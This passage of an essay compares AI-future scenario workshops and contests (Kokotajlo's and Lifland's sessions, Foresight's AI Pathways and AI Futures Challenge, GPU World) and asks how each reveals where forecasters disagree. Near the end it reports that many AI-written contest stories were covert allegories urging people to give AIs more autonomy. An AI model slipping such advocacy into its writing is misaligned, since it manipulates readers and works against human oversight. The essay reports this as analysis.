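| Up to the first AGI | 35 minutes | When will it arrive, and who will build it? How far behind will others be? Will anyone steal it? What goals will it have? |
| After the first AGI | 40 minutes | How much will AI speed up AI research? Will superintelligence follow? Will countries coordinate? What happens to humanity and to the resources of space? |

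The template removes the ambiguity of 2021 by stating that the "goal is NOT to entertain anyone or prove any sort of point" and asking writers for their "genuine best guess". It warns that any forecast this specific will be wrong somewhere, but still asks them to be concrete and as accurate as possible.

It also suggests definitions of AGI and superintelligence. AGI means a system that is as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper than human labour. Superintelligence might be as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. Without shared definitions, readers can't tell whether one person's AGI in 2028 and another's in 2035 are the same kind of system. A writer who answers the questions about the end of the story also can't stop just before the part that readers would dispute, as "What 2026 Looks Like" did.

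One drawback of ordering the pages on the wall by speed is that it draws attention to the disagreement people most likely already knew about. Two scenarios with AGI in 2029 would hang side by side even if a company controls it in one and an army controls it in the other. Sorting the pages again by who ends up in control would get different people talking to each other.

### Comparing scenarios in pairs

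After writing, pairs can look for the point where their scenarios diverge. In Kokotajlo's example, two writers agree about the next three years, but then one expects an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) and the other expects AI to transform the economy gradually. They then know which parts of the future they don't need to argue about and when events should start to show who was right.

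Instead of waiting three years, the writers can find an earlier test by asking what would have to be true in year three for each version of year four. One writer may expect AI to be choosing good experiments by then, while the other expects it only to be writing code faster. Neither had put this in the story, but both could look for signs of it within a year.

An earlier workshop used a more exact method, described in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, a report by Lifland and his fellow organisers. Participants wrote scenarios in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then discussed them in groups of three. For each scenario, they asked themselves when they would expect superintelligence if they saw the events happen up to a given stage. They asked similar questions about the chance of humanity losing power and the chance of a good future.

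Suppose Nadia expects superintelligence in 2045, and her partner Tom's scenario has it in 2031. She says that if his first two stages came true, she would move her estimate only to 2043. In the third stage, set in 2029, AI runs a company's research without human help. If that happened too, she would move her estimate to 2032. So Nadia and Tom largely agree about what would follow from automated research, but disagree about whether it will happen by 2029. If her estimate had stayed at 2043 after the third stage, they would have disagreed about the consequences of automating research.

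This method is well suited to finding cruxes, but not everyone liked it. Romeo Dean and a colleague ran a modified version for AISST, an AI safety student group, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours of alternating silent writing and small-group discussion. They left out the conditional questions and thought the session was better without them. Participants instead predicted scores on seven AI tests, which was too many for the time available, and the organisers later thought about three would have been enough.

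### Whether the sessions revealed anything new

Outsiders can't check the results of the session with the wall. Kokotajlo said he couldn't put its scenarios online because the participants had met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. He called the session a wonderful way to start conversations but gave no example of a disagreement that a pair discovered there.

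Six participants in Lifland's workshop, three of them anonymous, agreed to publish their scenarios. This let readers check them, which they could not do for scenarios that stayed on the wall. One reader went through the arithmetic in one scenario and calculated that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for a month at half their top speed, would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That was reasonably close to the scenario's estimate for training Google's Gemini Ultra, about 9 × 10²⁵, and the reader noticed that the research group behind the estimate had since lowered it.

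Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, which suggests that much of the benefit comes before anyone else reads the story. This slightly weakens the argument that people should write scenarios in order to compare them. The survey also can't replace asking each pair, before and after the session, what they thought they disagreed about. Lifland thought the workshop was valuable mostly because it made people do something they had already wanted to do.

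Writers working alone have had the same experience. While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote a private scenario and realised that companies falling behind in an AI race would suddenly have a reason to demand safety rules for everyone. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) took only three Sundays to write. Its writer wanted to make it normal to post quick, imperfect work, and reported that the exercise had prompted some further research and slightly changed their views.

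Privacy probably helps to attract people who work in the AI industry. Some participants and organisers of Lifland's workshop did, as do the people Kokotajlo most wanted to hear from. Somebody who wouldn't sign a public forecast may be willing to write one for a room of 30 people. But a private scenario can't provide the accountability that the AI 2027 team wanted from its critics.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 2021 announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, suggested that the organisers ask participants afterwards which questions should go on public forecasting sites. A pair that disagreed about automated research could then publish the question without publishing their stories or names. There is no sign that the organisers did this.

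The instruction to write a best guess also matters for the comparison. At a workshop in Berlin, the organisers assigned each group of five a dystopian, utopian or ambivalent future to develop, covering the next ten years. Hermann (2026), who guided the utopian group despite her doubts about utopias, reports in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* that the exercise left participants hopeful. The groups' scenarios were bound to differ because the organisers had assigned different endings, so comparing them would not show what the participants disagreed about.

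### Jasmine Sun's proposed workshop

Sun liked Kokotajlo's account enough to plan her own half-day session in San Francisco, on a weekend in August or September 2025. Participants would write for a couple of hours, then compare predictions in pairs and groups for another couple. She wanted people from many backgrounds, who needed only a basic familiarity with AI, and was particularly interested in AI's effects on society. Participants could choose a smaller subject than the whole future, such as jobs or relations between the US and China.

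She also thought dates were useful but not strictly necessary. Leaving them out would have made the exercise less intimidating, but it would also have made it harder for pairs to find where their stories diverged. She hoped to publish the results on a website.

It is unclear whether the workshop took place. Sun promised to email the details to people who signed up, so it could have gone ahead without a public announcement, but she doesn't seem to have published any scenarios from it. Her plan would have brought in people the other sessions probably missed. A teacher and an economist might agree with an AI researcher about what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 but disagree about whether schools or employers will use them.

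## Contests that fix the premise: AI Pathways, the AI Futures Challenge and GPU World

Most people who offered to bet against the AI 2027 authors wanted to bet on how soon AI would rapidly improve itself. An organiser can get past a dispute like this by settling the question in advance and asking everybody to write about the rest. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technologies, has done this twice since 2025. A stricter example is GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, a 2026 story contest with $100,000 in prizes. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models.)

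A *fixed premise* is a condition that every entrant has to accept, even if they don't believe it. For example, the 2022 worldbuilding contest required a good outcome. These newer projects fix different parts of the story, so people can disagree about different things.

### Two futures for readers to criticise

Foresight's Existential Hope programme published AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios that run to 2035, on 19 August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts and taking several rounds of comments on their drafts. Erkers announced the scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI* (elteerkers, 2025). She wrote that they had chosen futures people often mention but rarely describe in practical detail. She thought most discussion was about a few well-known paths with AGI, short timelines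 or centralised control.

In the first scenario, "Tool AI", people build powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own. The scenario explores whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. Aguirre, who helped organise the 2022 contest and contributed to this scenario, has described what counts as a tool using three features: autonomy, generality and capability. An auction bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is very capable but narrow. AGI combines all three features. Systems with two are more useful and riskier than systems with one, and he thinks they will take major efforts to manage.

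The other scenario is called "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration, an idea associated with the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who also contributed. In this scenario, progress comes from many small groups, and defensive technologies come first. Local solar and battery systems earn money by selling services to the electricity grid, and disconnect from it during a blackout. Container farms and seed co-operatives provide some food if large-scale agriculture fails. Scientists split their careers between universities, open-source projects and companies. One serious drawback in the scenario is that rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poor regions remain exposed.

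The Foresight Institute asked the public to criticize the scenarios, not to write their own. In a notice on LessWrong, it called the scenarios starting points, "not predictions or endorsements". The 26 named contributors hadn't endorsed them either. The forecasting site Metaculus published questions about milestones in each future, and Foresight offered a total of $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them.

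Paying for comments made sense because readers can learn little from a forecast alone when a scenario depends on a choice. Suppose forecasters estimate the probability of a medical breakthrough that could happen only if the world chose tools over agents. One thinks there is a 20% chance of that choice and a 50% chance that the breakthrough would follow. Another thinks there is a 50% chance of the choice but only a 20% chance that the breakthrough would follow. Both answer 10%, so readers would need their explanations to see that the first is much more confident in Tool AI as a plan.

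Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* page says that the comment prize ended in November 2025 and that the questions stay open until 2030. It doesn't name the eight winners, and it is unclear what they disputed. The project is separate from the "AI Pathways" workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran in 2023. In that workshop, professional forecasters and subject experts assigned probabilities to scenarios to find the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

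The clearest public exchange about Foresight's scenarios took place under the forum announcement, where one reader, Denkenberger, made nearly all the criticisms. The Tool AI report claimed that nearly every expert interviewed preferred that future, at least for the near term. This surprised Denkenberger, because a ban on AI agents had received little support in surveys he had run, including one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum. But he noted that his question implied a permanent ban. Erkers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as temporary, letting society build AGI later, when it was better prepared.

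So the two sets of opinions may not conflict. The experts also weren't a random sample. Aguirre, for one, has argued at length for stopping short of AGI. But if Tool AI is temporary, as Erkers's answer suggests, something has to stop companies from building agents in the meantime. That would be hard because they can often turn a tool into an agent just by letting software act on its answers. Erkers and her colleagues evidently saw the problem, since they recorded an interview in which they asked Aguirre to test the scenario's incentives and plausibility.

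The Tool AI scenario also includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. Denkenberger considered this very important, because people who lose their wages could keep some income and influence as owners. He saw less risk of poverty than the scenario describes, since he expected the automation of office work to increase demand for physical work until robots could do most of it. That isn't certain, because laid-off office workers would also compete for the physical jobs and push wages down.

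Most of his objections to the d/acc scenario concerned cost. Batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power, he wrote, while the cheap methods, such as pumping water uphill, work at large scale. Farms in containers are inefficient if they need artificial light. Small nuclear reactors might suit isolated parts of Alaska but would struggle to compete with bulk power. He also thought most scientists would rather specialise than juggle several careers. These points suggest that two key questions for d/acc have little to do with AI: how much more people would have to pay for local systems than for central ones, and whether the extra security is worth it.

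### A future in which AI has gone right

Existential Hope's *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* invited students and beginners to enter Foresight's next project, the AI Futures Challenge 2026, by 30 June. Entrants had to write about a realistic world that AI had changed for the better. The organisers argued that people won't reach success without a vivid picture of it.

The official page, *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, lists a $5,000 prize for the best world and five $1,000 prizes, for the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and transformed institution, and for the most inspiring vision. Anyone aged 16 or over could enter, alone or in a team. Entrants took a free 90-minute online course, then answered open-ended questions about their world and uploaded pictures or other media. Entering took much less work than it had in the 2022 contest.

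The Existential Hope team judged the entries itself, looking for imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and an ambitious future close enough to the present that a reader could trace a path to it. That last criterion only partly addresses Kokotajlo's objection to the 2022 contest, because a writer can describe every step from 2026 to 2035 and still assume that AI turns out to be easy to control.

The organisers promised to name the winners in mid-July, but there seems to be no public record of who won or how many people entered. In June the gallery of worlds had ten pages, with eight worlds on the first, which suggests a total of at most about 80. That total includes worlds from earlier rounds and at least one test of the submission form, so it isn't a count of entries.

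"Cities of Orare", which won first place in an earlier round of Existential Hope's programme, is set in 2045. AI-assisted prediction markets spread across Africa and then the world, leading to better policies, a fairer economy and stronger democracy. "Peace Through Prophecy", a second-prize winner in the 2022 contest, also relies on prediction markets. Both worlds assume governments would act on better forecasts. A sceptic would say that governments often ignore good forecasts already, but that objection is hard to raise in a contest that requires things to go well.

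The worlds at the front of the gallery in June also resemble Foresight's own scenarios. In "The Open Horizon Network" and "The Dawn of the Living Council", the big technology companies' networks have been replaced by 2035. "The Golden Future World" has decentralised clean energy, and in "Promptopia 2035" AI exists mainly as Tool AI. These similarities shouldn't be counted as independent agreement among four people, because the entrants may have learned the ideas from the organisers. Four of the course's guest lecturers, Aguirre, Anton Korinek, Christine Peterson and Glen Weyl, had contributed to AI Pathways.

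A more basic reason such entries reveal few disagreements is that different worlds don't have to contradict each other. If one writer reaches a good 2035 through free AI tutors and another through cheap clean energy, both can be right. To find a disagreement, the organisers would have to ask each writer which step their world depends on most, and whether a rival's main step would have been enough without it. The writer with the tutors might answer that cheap energy does little for people who can't get a decent education, and the other writer could then reply.

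The programme will probably run more contests. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the programme and bring in people from more parts of the world.

### One GPU per person

GPU World specified how the technology develops and let entrants decide the ending. They had to imagine that progress in the best AI models stops on 1 September 2026. Afterwards AI becomes faster and cheaper, but never superhuman and never considerably better across the board. Companies keep making GPUs, and by 2040 the world has the equivalent of 8 billion of them. Everybody then has round-the-clock access to a model as good as Fable or Sol, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026.

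Each person could submit one piece of fiction or nonfiction, of 1,000 to 5,000 words, by 31 October. First prize is $40,000, second is $20,000 and third is $12,000. Seven other finalists get $4,000 each.

After a preliminary screening, three judges were to read the best ten entries. The judges are the science fiction novelist Neal Stephenson, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, and Matt Huang, a co-founder of the investment firm Paradigm, which supports the contest. GPU World planned to announce the winners in December 2026 but apparently had not done so by 4 December.

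Companies now make only a few million GPUs a year that can run the best models efficiently. If they make 4 million every year, they will have made 56 million by 2040, or one for every 143 people, but many of those will be useless by then. *AI in 2035*, a hopeful scenario on a personal website, assumes that GPUs are worthless about five years after purchase. In that case, only about 20 million would still be in use, and the number would have to grow 400-fold to reach 8 billion, or one per person.

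The premise asks only for the *equivalent* of one Nvidia B300, a current data-centre chip, for each person, so a scenario doesn't have to include eight billion of them. A B300 can draw about 1.4 kilowatts, and eight billion running at full power would need roughly three times as much electricity as the world uses today. Most of the increase would therefore probably have to come from better chips and more efficient ways of running the models. A writer who expects such gains could put a frontier model in every phone, but one who expects smaller gains has to explain thousands of new power stations, including who owns them and who lives next to them.

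Entrants can also disagree about how evenly the chips are spread. If the richest billion people control 90% of the computing power, they have about seven GPUs each, while the other 7 billion have one for every nine people. Everybody could still have a frontier model to talk to, since one chip can serve several people at once. But a company in a rich country, unlike a village school, could set a thousand copies to work on a problem.

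### What entrants can still disagree about

GPU World entries are not evidence about whether AI progress will stop, because the contest required entrants to assume that it had. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after the date on which progress stops in the contest's premise, and nearly two months before the entry deadline. The release did not affect the entrants' task, which was to describe what would follow if progress had stopped.

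Fixing how capable AI becomes can reveal other disagreements. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence within a few years, while a sceptic might expect AI to remain much as it is now. If each wrote an honest GPU World entry and the entries agreed about 2040, the two would disagree only about how capable AI will become. If the entries differed, they would have found a second disagreement that the first had obscured.

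This could easily happen with surveillance. If the police in a country of 50 million people recorded every phone call, and each person talked for 20 minutes a day, they would need about 2 million officers working eight-hour shifts to listen to everything. The shortage of listeners would protect nearly everyone. In GPU World that protection disappears, because the police can assign a model to each citizen.

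One writer might therefore predict a police state. Another might answer that each citizen also has a model, which can set up secure communications, explain their legal rights and search officials' public spending for signs of corruption. They agree about what the models can do, but probably disagree because of access to information, since the police can demand a citizen's records and the citizen usually can't demand theirs. To test this, the first writer could say whether a police state would still emerge if courts kept call recordings from the police. If it would, the prediction depends on something else, perhaps a belief that the courts would give in.

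On jobs, fixing the premise separates what AI can do from what employers do with it, two questions that people often confuse. Suppose a model can take over 70% of the work in translation. One writer concludes that 70% of translators lose their jobs. Another expects cheaper translation to triple the demand for it. Translators would then do 30% of the work on three times as much translation, which would keep 90% as many of them employed as before. The writers could look for an answer in professions where AI has already cut costs, without having to predict what future models can do.

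Education may be the easiest of these disagreements to test. GPU World's organisers ask whether infinitely patient tutors will revolutionise it. They might if children mainly lack good explanations, but if children mainly lack motivation, a free tutor could make things worse, because the same model can do their homework. Researchers could find out before 2040 by giving some schools unlimited access to today's best models, withholding it from similar schools, and comparing results a few years later on exams taken without AI.

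Stopping AI at a level that already exists lets critics test some of a scenario's claims by experiment. Critics who doubt AI 2027's claims about what a superintelligence would do can't run an experiment on one. However, GPU World assumes that everybody has a model, and a trial in 20 schools can't show how employers would treat exam results once every child in the world had a tutor.

The premise excludes some people's main objection. A reader might think that governments and companies would never let everyone have equally good AI, because they profit from keeping it scarce. That reader can write about unequal ownership of chips or models that secretly serve advertisers, but can't write a story in which most people never get access.

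### When different stories don't mean different beliefs

GPU World accepts fiction and didn't ask entrants for their best guesses, and a writer competing for $40,000 has good reason to choose a striking future over a likely one. Two entrants could therefore agree on the odds of a police state and still write opposite stories. The organisers could check whether the finalists' expectations differ as much as their stories by asking each of the ten for a few probabilities, such as the chance that most schools in the premise's 2040 still have human teachers. This would take the finalists about an hour.

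The halt can cause false disagreements too, because the premise gives no reason for it. The phrase "business as usual" seems to exclude a catastrophe, but either a treaty or a technical limit would fit. Inspectors who enforce a treaty might also monitor how people use AI, so a writer who chooses a treaty is more likely to describe heavy surveillance. A writer who chooses a technical limit has to explain why investors keep paying for chips, given that they lose interest in CFG's Plateau scenario.

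Writers reveal more when they choose their own assumptions. *AI in 2035* also assumes no fundamental leap towards AGI, but it describes this and two other assumptions as "mild", so readers know the author doesn't find them far-fetched. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which presents CFG's scenarios, includes a plateau as one of five possibilities, so a policymaker can compare it with the other four. GPU World offers no alternative to its halt, which rules out such a comparison but also keeps entrants from spending all 5,000 words on whether the halt is realistic.

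AI-written entries are another difficulty. The AI Futures Challenge allowed AI tools. GPU World permits them but discourages their use, warns that they tend to make writing less original, and asks entrants to disclose any use. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the Hacker News user networked quotes Branwen on a contest for AI-written stories. Branwen found that a large share of the stories were hidden allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more autonomy. Most of the judges hadn't noticed this when they read the semi-finalists.

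If the same thing happened in GPU World, ten entries that agreed about the future of work might all reflect the output of one model. Disclosing AI use would help, but GPU World only requests it, and the entrants who rely most on AI have the least reason to admit it.

GPU World has promised to publish only the three winners, which may be too few to show what most entrants expected from a world full of cheap AI. The organisers could legally release the rest, because every entrant had to choose a licence that lets others republish the work for non-commercial purposes. The rejected entries might be more useful than the winners for finding disagreements, because judges who reward originality will tend to choose unusual views.
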